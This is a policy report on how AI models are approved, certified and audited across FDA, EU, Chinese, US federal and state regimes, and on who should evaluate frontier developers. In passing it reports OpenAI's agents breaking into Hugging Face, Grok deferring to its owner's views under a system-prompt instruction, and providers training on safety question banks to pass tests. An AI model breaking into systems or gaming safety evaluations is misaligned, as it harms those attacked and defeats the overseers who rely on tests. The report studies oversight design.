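When an AI model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can change it for everyone at once, a large advantage over makers of chips and voting machines. In July 2025 xAI found that Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some questions. The company changed the system prompt while still working on a fix to the underlying model (The Decoder, 2025). By contrast, Yubico had to offer customers replacement devices, and counties may keep the same voting software for years. Because hosted AI models can be changed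 so quickly, the wait for approval could easily be the longest part of a repair.

Central control spreads mistakes just as quickly. In February 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), users noticed because they could read the system prompt, and xAI said it removed the instruction as soon as they pointed it out. Letting developers make changes before approval would allow quick repairs but also let through changes like this one, so somebody would still have to monitor the model in use.

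The advantage also disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the old version, with or without its filters, and the developer cannot fix those copies. A flaw that testers miss before release is therefore much harder to correct, which strengthens the case for thorough testing beforehand.

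## AI approval rules already in force

Regulators in several countries already decide which changes to an AI product need a fresh review. The FDA has the most experience. By June 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring such devices after sale. Newer rules in the European Union, China and the United States cover products such as hiring software, chatbots and the most capable general-purpose models.

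| Regime | What the approval covers | Change that triggers a new review | Choice of methods | Who can allow a departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | One device, including its AI model | One that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved plan covers it | The maker proposes its own, then must keep to them | The FDA |
| EU, high-risk systems | One system for a stated purpose | A "substantial modification" | Open, but official standards are the easier route | Methods need no permission; national authorities can postpone an assessment |
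| China, generative AI services | A service for the public | An "important" update, which the provider reassesses itself | Minimum scores, with test methods "for reference" | No named authority |
| US federal framework | The most capable new models | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| California, New York and Illinois | Nothing; developers publish their own safety frameworks | In California, a new or substantially modified model needs a new public report | The developer's own | No permission needed |

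Only the medical device rules have operated long enough to influence many AI products. The EU's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, China's standard is about a year old, and the US framework is a few months old. The wording of these newer rules shows what incentives companies will have, but there is little evidence yet of the rules' effects.

### Why medical AI began with frozen models

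The FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* defines a "locked" algorithm as one that always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from new cases, so it might classify a scan as harmless in January and flag the same scan in June. The AI devices the FDA had authorised by 2019 typically used locked algorithms.

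The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. If the model retrains itself after testing, the maker's evidence of accuracy applies only to the earlier version.

A maker could still improve a locked model by retraining it in the laboratory and submitting the new version. But the FDA's software rules generally required a review when a model was retrained on new data, even if a mammogram program had only become better at finding suspicious lesions and its maker made no new claims about it.

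A locked medical model cannot adjust when hospitals buy different scanners or treat different patients, so its accuracy can decline. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture this kind of gradual decline, which does not count as a reportable event.

### How the FDA's change plans work

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to accept a "predetermined change control plan", a form of pre-approved change plan, along with a device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, says a plan for an AI device should have three parts:

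1. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make and how the device should perform after each.
2. A modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks.

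The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device application. After that, the manufacturer can make any listed change without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and records what it did. A plan can also cover changes the software makes automatically, so in principle the FDA can now approve an adaptive algorithm.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a scarring of the lungs). Under Fibresolve's plan, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share without it that it correctly clears). The maker had to test the new version on patients whose data had not been used in training, and show that it did no worse than the old one for particular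 groups of patients. These conditions guard against unintended changes that retraining can cause.

If a competitor claims equivalence to a device that has changed under a plan, Congress also requires it to compare its own device with the version the FDA originally reviewed. This prevents changes that no official has examined from becoming the baseline for other products. However, it also means a newcomer only has to match the original version, which may be outdated and less accurate.

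The maker chooses the methods in its plan but must then follow them. If it makes a listed change by a different method, it will probably need to submit a new application. The FDA warns that departing from a plan would generally put the device in violation of federal law. Suppose that two years after approval a firm finds a better way to test whether its model misses disease in older patients. It can add the new test, but it cannot drop the old one without going back to the FDA. Keeping an outdated test probably does little harm in most cases. The harm would be greater if the plan required a training method that had since proved inferior.

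The guidance is not binding, so a maker can propose a plan with a different structure if the plan meets the legal requirements. The FDA decides whether to accept the plan and encourages makers to ask for its views before they apply.

### Why so few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 of them (5.4 per cent) had a change plan. Ariel Stern, who measured the longer approval times for new kinds of device, was one of the researchers. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, the researchers consider the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say that the barriers have not yet been identified.

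A rough calculation suggests one barrier. Suppose a plan costs *P* to write and get accepted, the maker expects *n* updates, and each update would otherwise cost *r* to submit separately. If only a share *q* of the updates turn out to fit the plan, it saves money when

*P* < *qnr*

Suppose a plan costs 80 per cent as much as one submission and covers half of all updates. A maker that expects one update would save, on average, half the cost of a submission and lose money on the plan, while a maker that expects four would save the cost of two submissions, more than the plan costs. Plans therefore suit products with frequent and predictable updates, but updates to many AI devices may be neither.

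Predictability is the harder condition to meet. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026), written by five specialists in law, health policy and industry, argues that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee the changes they will want. It adds that in practice a plan can be only as flexible as the regulator allows.

The same article describes the closest case to observed lock-in among these regimes. Under European device law, an update to an AI model may count as a significant change and require a new assessment. Freyer and colleagues write that the resulting paperwork and cost often lead makers to sell devices with fixed models.

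But the article gives no count of such cases, and one of the five works for Philips, which sells medical devices. Nobody has compared the same company's software with and without the approval requirement, as was possible with OpenSSL. Some makers might freeze their models even without the requirement, because doctors prefer a tool that behaves predictably or because retraining has its own risks. The low number of plans doesn't prove that makers are freezing their models, since a maker without a plan can still submit each update separately.

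### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery. Others are systems for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job or loan applicants. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the Act's term for the company responsible for it) must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

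A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. For a program that ranks job applicants, fixing a crash bug would probably not count. Retraining it on new applications might, because this could affect its accuracy or its treatment of different groups. Using it to choose which employees to dismiss would change its purpose.

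The AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for a security patch that leaves the system compliant. This is more lenient than FIPS 140, under which any change inside the module boundary leaves the new version without a certificate. The Act also has its own version of a pre-approved change plan, in which future changes that a provider describes in its original technical documents do not count as substantial modifications.

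The Act does not specify how much detail this description needs, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. A provider might write that it will "retrain the model periodically on new data" and later find that an authority considers this too vague. The Act's definition of a substantial modification also differs from the equivalent concept in European device law, so a maker of medical AI has to judge each update by two tests. When hospital equipment makers were unsure whether the FDA had to approve security patches, some of them left machines unpatched. Uncertainty about substantial modifications could have the same effect, but there is no evidence of this yet because the requirements are still a year away.

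Exceptions under the Act mostly concern timing. For exceptional reasons, such as protecting people's lives and health, a national authority can let a high-risk system onto the market before its assessment is complete, but the provider still has to finish the assessment.

### Europe's late technical standards

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing harmonised standards that turn these requirements into concrete steps. Once the European Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Authorities must then assume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

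The Act does not require companies to use the harmonised standards, but a company that uses another method must itself prove that the method is good enough. For some biometric systems, a provider that has fully applied the standards may assess its own system, while one that has not must pay an outside body to do it. A better method that departs from the standards therefore has to be worth the price of that assessment as well as its own engineering cost. This creates a risk of lock-in, but only while the standards lag behind the best methods.

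For now, the standards are late rather than outdated. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. A presentation published by the Council of the EU shows that the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026 and projected delivery in the second half of that year. One standard, on companies' quality management systems, was ready in July 2026 and entered into force in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

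To catch up, the two standards bodies shortened their procedure. Normally their members comment on a draft, the drafters revise it, and the members then hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that if members supported a draft at the comment stage, the bodies would skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary, and plan to start work on the next version as soon as they publish the first.

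It is a reasonable trade, since companies need something to work from. But the first version may contain faults that members have already pointed out, and companies will build their procedures around it. Adopting the second version will then mean changing habits, software and paperwork as well as the document itself. A new version also gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and cited it, so for a time companies may have more reason to follow the older one. US headlamp law had a similar problem with its dated test.

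### An exemption for systems already on sale

Partly because the standards were late, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year late.

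The Commission had wanted to tie the requirements' start date to when the standards were ready. The final text sets fixed dates, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the requirements will apply even if some standards are late again.

The Act's transitional rules create its clearest incentive for lock-in. According to Modulos, which sells compliance software, a high-risk system that is on the market before the new dates is exempt from the requirements until its design changes significantly. Only systems that public authorities use have a final deadline, 2 August 2030, by which they must comply even if their design hasn't changed.

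Suppose a company starts selling a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027. It never has to do a conformity assessment if it leaves the design alone, but it has to meet every requirement for high-risk systems if it redesigns the tool to make fewer mistakes. In the lock-in inequality, the entire cost of compliance becomes part of *r*, the certification burden of the improvement. Boeing had similar reasons for updating the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, as does a voting machine maker that keeps patching an old system.

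The effect may be weaker in AI because models improve so quickly that a company selling a three-year-old design would probably lose customers to its competitors. Exempting existing systems also has a benefit. Without an exemption, companies would have to bring every system into compliance on the same day or take it off the market, which could remove useful products along with bad ones. An end date, such as the 2030 date for public authorities, limits the problem by giving companies a reason only to postpone an improvement, not to abandon it.

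### How the EU treats general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under a different part of the Act and do not need a certificate before release. Their developers can show compliance by following a code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025 and the Commission endorsed. Developers that don't sign the code can show compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses.

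The code's chapter on safety and security, which covers only the most capable models, is closer to an outcome-based rule than most of the standards in earlier cases. It lists security measures under the objectives they serve. A developer that departs from a listed measure must replace it with one that achieves the same objective. If a developer finds a more efficient way to reach equal or better safety, this counts under the code as progress that others might adopt.

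PCI DSS offers a similar choice through its customised approach, but an assessor has to design tests for each substitute before the company can pass. The code has no such step, which makes a new method easier to adopt, but a poor substitute may stay in place until the Commission notices it.

The code also limits which changes need a new review. A developer must update its risk report if it has reason to think its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because new tools have made the model more capable. If the developer's own change to the model is the reason, it must finish updating the report before releasing that change. A repair that only reduces risk should not trigger this rule, so, unlike a repair to a cryptographic module, it should not have to wait.

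### China's numerical requirements

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, not compulsory. But according to its introduction, it supports the registration, testing and evaluation of services that could shape public opinion, so a company that wants to register a chatbot has good reason to follow it.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation, defines safety through 31 kinds of risk. They include privacy breaches, discrimination and incorrect medical information, but the first group is political and includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system. A high score therefore partly measures how well a model follows Chinese censorship rules.

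| What the provider needs | Minimum size | Updates | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of keywords for filtering | 10,000 | Weekly | None |
| Questions that test for unsafe answers | 2,000 | Monthly | At least 90% safe answers in a sample of 1,000 or more |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Monthly | Refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Monthly | Refuses at most 5% of a sample of 300 or more |

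Nearly all these figures are minimums, so they don't prevent a provider from doing better. The keyword list, for instance, must have at least 200 entries for each of eight political and criminal risks and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500 entries, and the provider chooses the other 7,500.

Most of the numbers are also less binding than they look. The main text contains the 90 per cent pass mark and a duty to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but the list sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix headed "for Reference". An earlier document, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) also translated, covered the keyword list and question banks in its main text. The authorities have therefore made these methods less rigid, at least formally.

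Keyword lists are the most likely example of an outdated method that the standard keeps in use. A list cannot distinguish a history student's question about terrorism from a request for help with an attack. A classification model has a better chance because it processes the whole sentence. The standard lets providers use classification models and other methods, but for models that run on a user's own phone or computer, it requires "technologies such as keyword libraries". An official handling a registration can also count 10,000 keywords much more easily than assess a classifier, so a provider might keep the list for the official's benefit. This would do little harm, because a list costs little and can run alongside a better method.

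The paired refusal tests are well designed. A filter that blocked every mention of a sensitive subject would easily pass the first test but fail the second, whose questions cover ordinary matters of Chinese history, religion and ethnicity as well as gender and health. Many safety tests measure only one kind of mistake, so a developer can pass them by making the model less useful.

The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the model's own output, before any filtering. A model could give 100 unsafe answers to 1,000 test questions and still pass. The mark may be this low because the provider is supposed to add safeguards such as input filters and human monitors. Testing the model without filters also lets the provider improve them without affecting the test result, which avoids one of the problems with certifying a whole AI product.

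Providers also build their own question banks, which is a more serious weakness. The standard lists training a model with a bank of risky questions and then retesting it as one way to make it safer. Suppose a provider uses the same questions for training and for its official assessment. A model that would answer 85 per cent of new questions safely, and has learned safe answers to 40 per cent of the rest, would score 91 per cent and pass. Monthly updates would help only if the new questions were really different from the old ones.

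After an important update, the provider repeats the safety assessment in-house and keeps a record. It doesn't have to wait for an outside evaluator, so safety fixes can go out at once. Providers of models on phones must also be able to send out security patches. The standard doesn't define an important update, so a provider could call a major change minor. CSET's introduction to the translation expresses doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies release new models and how fiercely they compete.

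### Whether the US framework amounts to a licence

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process that gives the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have authorised such a requirement without existing legal authority or a new act of Congress.

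Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a law that did give it authority to impose export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but the public lost access altogether. The models returned on 1 July, according to a Lawfare analysis from October 2026. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the apparent cause was a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safety rules. It criticises the government for acting without a formal test or an agreed threshold for what is too dangerous.

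On 26 June OpenAI gave only a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6, and said the government had requested this limit. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events together amount to licensing, although no single one does. The think tank regularly criticizes the administration, but the argument does not depend on its politics. OpenAI could legally have ignored the request, but it could hardly have felt free to do so after watching a competitor lose two products overnight. Firms that depend on federal contracts are in a similar position with FIPS 140 validation.

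The evidence so far is three models from two companies within a month. It shows that the government can make its requests very hard to refuse, but not that it will do so for every new model.

The administration reportedly finished the framework's text in early August but has not published it, so it is difficult to judge whether the framework could lock in weaker practices. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* asks what triggers a review. If the trigger is the amount of computing power used in training, companies will know in advance which models it covers. But that measure misses later changes, such as further training on a small set of examples, that can make a model much more capable at little cost.

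Secrecy can discourage improvements. A developer may put off a small change, such as Anthropic's early adjustment to a Fable 5 filter, because it doesn't know whether the change requires another 30 days of government access, even if the government would not have objected. There is no report of a developer delaying a safety fix for this reason. The withdrawal in June disrupted customers for nineteen days, but that disruption resulted from enforcement and isn't evidence of lock-in.

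Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. One reason is that the framework relies on cooperation, and the government can't expect that from the Chinese laboratories that make many of the best open models. The burden of advance review therefore falls on hosted models, which are the easiest to fix after release.

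### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most capable models but do not approve the models themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework that explains how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns.

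SB 53 does not prescribe any test. The developer chooses its own methods and can change them, but it must explain in its framework how it takes account of national and international standards. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified model no later than the model's release. The developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, so each company in effect writes its own definition.

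These rules create very little risk of lock-in. A developer that finds a better safety test can adopt it the same day and explain the change afterwards, and it can make repairs without waiting for official approval. However, the rules set a weak minimum standard. A company could use the same procedure to replace a demanding test with an easier one, and it is left to critics, customers and the state to notice.

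New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The short reporting deadline affects how soon officials learn of a problem and leaves the developer free to fix it in the meantime.

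Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026 and effective at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit does not delay releases or repairs the way waiting for a certificate can. It could still affect developers' methods if auditors come to prefer safety measures that are easy to check, as PCI DSS assessors may prefer a 90-day password limit. A developer might then keep using a familiar test to satisfy the auditor after its own engineers have stopped trusting it.

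## Who should evaluate AI developers

An audit of an AI developer is worth little if the auditor has reason to go easy on its client, as many of Gujarat's factory auditors did. Anyone designing a scheme for the most capable models must decide who chooses, pays and can dismiss the evaluator, and who can change the standard. Some proposals rely on government inspectors or on official approval before release. Others would have governments license private evaluators that compete for developers' business.

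### RAND's four models

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US research organisation RAND, compares four ways of getting developers to protect their models from theft, misuse and tampering. It covers only security, but the same choices about evaluators arise in safety testing.

Under the strictest model, Congress would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department. Its own staff would inspect developers, and government hackers would test the defences of the largest ones. A five-member board would sort developers into tiers by the computing power they use in training. Every developer would have to follow fixed controls. Those in the top tier would also have to achieve certain results, such as keeping a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, but could choose how to do so. Fines for the worst violations might start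 at $10 million, and the regulator could halt training.

The second model would apply only to developers that supply the federal government. FedRAMP, which already reviews cloud services, would add an AI branch. The developer would choose an evaluator from an accredited list, and FedRAMP would use the findings to decide whether agencies could use the developer's AI model. An authorisation might last two years, but major updates would need a reassessment. A developer that updates its models every few months could therefore face delays like those of FIPS 140 revalidation.

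In the third model, developers would form a consortium that writes the standard, accredits auditors and publishes a list of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its rulings. The fourth model has no certificate. The government would offer developers technical standards, threat intelligence and help with testing, and leave the rest to them.

Mitch and colleagues rate the government-enforced standard highest for security and compliance, but also consider it the heaviest burden on industry. They warn that developers with no stake in the rules may do only the minimum, and that the government may lack the expertise to keep the rules current. A consortium would have the expertise but would probably set lenient rules to attract members. These ratings are judgements based on interviews and seven existing compliance regimes, since nobody has tried any of the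 four models on AI developers.

### Licensed private evaluators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments require developers to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. The government sets a required result, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars. Each private regulator devises its own rules, tests and monitoring software, and must show the government that they achieve that result. Developers can choose their regulator and switch to another.

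Hadfield and Clark argue that the alternatives fall short because legislators cannot turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough, and the industry bodies that can do so do not answer to voters. That accountability matters because many AI standards involve disputed values. Engineers can reasonably decide how to stop a boiler from exploding, but what counts as discrimination in hiring is a legal and political question. The public also cannot easily check the standards engineers write. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards from ISO, the international standards body, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents.

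*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar but voluntary system. A private evaluator would certify developers that meet the evaluator's safety and security standards, and would audit them every year. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of a certified developer's models could not sue the developer, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares this with telephone fraud, whose victims cannot sue the phone company.

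The certificate would cover the company rather than a model, because developers change their models almost weekly. This would avoid much of the trouble with certificates that lapse after every change. A government commission would license the evaluators but would have no broad power to write rules, which Ball hopes would limit political interference.

Fathom, a non-profit organisation where Ball was a fellow, has turned the idea into model legislation. Under its model, a government sets safety goals, and competing evaluators develop the technical criteria for meeting them. Several states have taken up the idea. Connecticut passed a law in 2026 for a pilot with up to five licensed evaluators, whose certificates would help a developer in court but not fully protect it. On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed one law that sets criteria for designating evaluators and another that requires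 auditors to register from 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards were ready.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would require the largest AI developers to use licensed evaluators. It would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. An evaluator would apply to the Commerce Department with a plan describing its methods and how it will keep them up to date. The department would have to revoke the licence if advances in technology made the methods obsolete. None of the cryptography, voting machine or payment card schemes seems to have had such a rule for its laboratories. The bill was still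 before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill would also require a broader group of developers to hire an auditor each year to check whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. This test is weaker because a developer that promises little can easily keep its promises. An advocate from Fathom makes the same distinction in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which compares independent verification to a crash test of the product.

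### Approval on the model of the FDA

The maker of a high-risk medical device pays for the tests and submits the evidence, and the FDA's own reviewers judge it. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that the United States should seriously consider the same arrangement for the most capable AI models, and cites an earlier paper on the idea by Carpenter and Ezell, *An FDA for AI*. *Certified Safe* also lists steps that the government should pursue before it applies approval rules to these models.

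| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can dismiss the evaluator | Who can change the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced security standard | Government, using its own inspectors | Mostly the government, presumably | Government | The regulator and its board |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developer, from an accredited list | Developer, presumably | FedRAMP, by ending accreditation | FedRAMP, under a board of agency officials |
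| Industry-led certification | Unspecified | Unspecified | The consortium, by ending accreditation | A committee of the consortium |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developer | Developer, with some government testing | Developer | Developer |
| Hadfield and Clark | Developer, from licensed regulators | Developer | Government | Government for results, private regulators for methods |
| Ball | Developer, if it opts in | Developer | A government commission | The private evaluator |
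| Fathom's model law | Developer, if it opts in | Developer | Government | Government for goals, evaluators for criteria |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed evaluators | Developer | Commerce Department | Congress for the goal, evaluators for methods |
| FDA-style approval | The agency | Developer for the evidence | Government | The agency, within the law |

### Should developers hire their own referees?

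In every proposal based on licensed private evaluators, the developer chooses and pays its evaluator. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, considers this a key design flaw. Its article in AI Frontiers, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that evaluators would have a financial reason to keep their standards low.

Product makers shopped for lenient laboratories under ITSEC and Common Criteria, and websites with TRUSTe's seal were less trustworthy than those without it. Evaluators of AI developers could face even more pressure to be lenient because they have so few potential customers. A laboratory that tests encryption modules may have dozens of clients, but an evaluator of the largest AI developers might have three and would lose a third of its income if one left. Developers also have far more bargaining power because evaluators need their cooperation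 to see unreleased models.

Ball expects developers to seek out the most lenient evaluator and proposes a collective penalty to deter this. If the government revoked an evaluator's licence for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would therefore avoid an evaluator that also certified careless developers.

Suppose a lenient evaluator has five developers as clients, and each has a 2 per cent chance in any year of causing a disaster that makes the evaluator lose its licence. Each developer then has a 7.8 per cent chance of losing its protection because of the other four (1 − 0.98<sup>4</sup>). If the protection is worth $100 million a year, the expected loss is $7.8 million. A developer that saves more than this by avoiding delays and safety work would still choose the lenient evaluator.

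The government might also hesitate to carry out the threat, because doing so would punish developers that had done nothing wrong. According to Anderson, no laboratory lost its licence for cutting corners under ITSEC. Mitch and colleagues found that most of the regimes they studied reserved punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations.

Ball calls this protection from lawsuits a safe harbour. It resembles the legal defence whose loss seems to have made some medical devices safer. The comparison is imperfect because Rogers studied injuries from the devices themselves, while the safe harbour covers only misuse by other people. Ball also argues that lawsuits are a poor safeguard, because courts award very different damages for similar harms and only about half of the money reaches the victims. But a developer can do a lot to prevent misuse, for example by adding filters, and it would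 have less reason to exceed the evaluator's standard if nobody could sue it over misuse.

The FRONTIER Act goes further than Ball on enforcement. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if the models it verified proved inadequately safe. The evaluator could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This gives evaluators a strong reason to report what they find. It could also lead them to recommend every precaution they can think of, in the hope that one will later protect their licence.

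The most direct remedy would be to stop developers from choosing their evaluators. A government could assign licensed evaluators at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck their work, as the researchers did successfully in Gujarat. Evaluators would still compete for licences and for bonuses based on accuracy, but developers could not reward them for leniency. As with security laboratories, though, rechecks might not reveal what the tests themselves had missed.

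LawAI proposes compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay for the resulting damage, so it has reason to look carefully even if nobody checks its work. The insurers who founded Underwriters' Laboratories had the same motive. In a separate article, LawAI points out that insurers already examine a company's security closely before selling it cover against cyberattacks.

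*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives reasons to doubt that relying on insurers would work soon. Insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist, so they cannot price the risk. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced risks and did little to reduce them. Insurers also have no financial reason to prevent losses above their policy limits. If a policy pays at most $500 million and a disaster costs $50 billion, the insurer bears 1 per cent of the loss.

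These two ideas could work together. An insurer that cannot inspect a model itself could hire a licensed evaluator, who would answer to a client that loses money if the evaluator misses something. The law would have to stop developers from setting up their own insurers, since the developer would then be the client again. It would also have to leave developers open to lawsuits, or there would be little to insure. This makes the combination hard to reconcile with Ball's safe harbour.

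### Safety staff and outdated official tests

A pseudonymous writer known as 1a3orn objects to official standards no matter who applies them. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes the case through short stories. In the first, a safety researcher named Alice suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has explored. But the model has become slightly worse at recognising some unusual faces, such as those with tattoos or heavy piercings, and the regulator will not approve it until she fixes this. Alice's manager agrees that the flaw hardly matters and that the rules are out of date, but he orders her to work on nothing else because getting models approved is the safety team's job.

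1a3orn presents the stories as patterns, not predictions, but expects more than one to come true under heavy regulation. Nearly every AI safety theorist has a different theory, so any official list of tests will probably omit something that matters. The rules then do harm even if each test is reasonable, because safety staff have limited time and must spend it on the required tests. Something similar happened to OpenSSL in 2007, when a harmless bug delayed the repair of a dangerous one.

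In another story, a small laboratory cannot get permission for a harmless experiment, while defence contractors and large AI companies get theirs easily because the forms suit them. There is evidence for this pattern too, as Mitch and colleagues cite complaints from small firms, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, that security rules for defence contractors keep them out of the market. The FRONTIER Act would reduce the problem by exempting smaller developers. But the Commerce Department could only raise the bill's size thresholds, not lower them, so the bill could not easily cover a small company that learned to build a dangerous model cheaply.

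Supporters of licensed evaluators can reply that Alice's trouble comes from a fixed test that only Congress or a slow agency can change. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for not freezing a single testing method into law. An evaluator that could set its own methods might drop the face-recognition test and ask Alice what worried her. But 1a3orn warns readers to consider whether a proposed fix would fail in the same way. This one could, because an evaluator that needs to defend its licence may prefer a familiar test to an unusual one it would have to justify.

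The stronger reply is that removing the regulator would not give Alice more time. In the story, she has spent two months looking for dangers while her manager's boss grew impatient to launch. Without a regulator, the company might have released the model earlier. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and founded an institute that promotes independent audits. In an interview quoted by The Decoder, he says that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts and that the companies "kind of write their own rules".

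An opinion piece in Fortune (2026), published weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, makes a similar argument by analogy. If Boeing found a structural problem in a new aircraft, it would not decide alone whether the aircraft could fly. The 737 MAX crashes show that this protection can fail, but afterwards regulators could keep the aircraft grounded until they were satisfied with the repair. Without an outside authority, the industry would have had to decide for itself whether the repair was good enough.

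### Who has to prove what

Some critics who fear that AI could cause human extinction think developers should have to prove that their work is safe before they continue. In a 2026 debate on an online AI safety forum, they argued that current practice instead lets developers carry on until somebody shows that a model is dangerous. Leading researchers disagree about whether AI could kill everyone, and the critics consider that disagreement reason enough to stop.

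Critics also argue that evaluators make matters worse. An evaluator that relies on a developer for access to its models may be reluctant to criticise it in public, but its involvement still makes the developer look responsible. Evaluations also take money and talent away from campaigns for binding laws, and without such laws a bad result has no consequences. If the danger arose during a model's development, testing the finished model would come too late.

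How much the burden of proof matters depends on how good the tests are. Suppose that 10 per cent of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 60 per cent of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. Among models that pass, the share that are dangerous is

(0.10 × 0.40)/(0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4.3%

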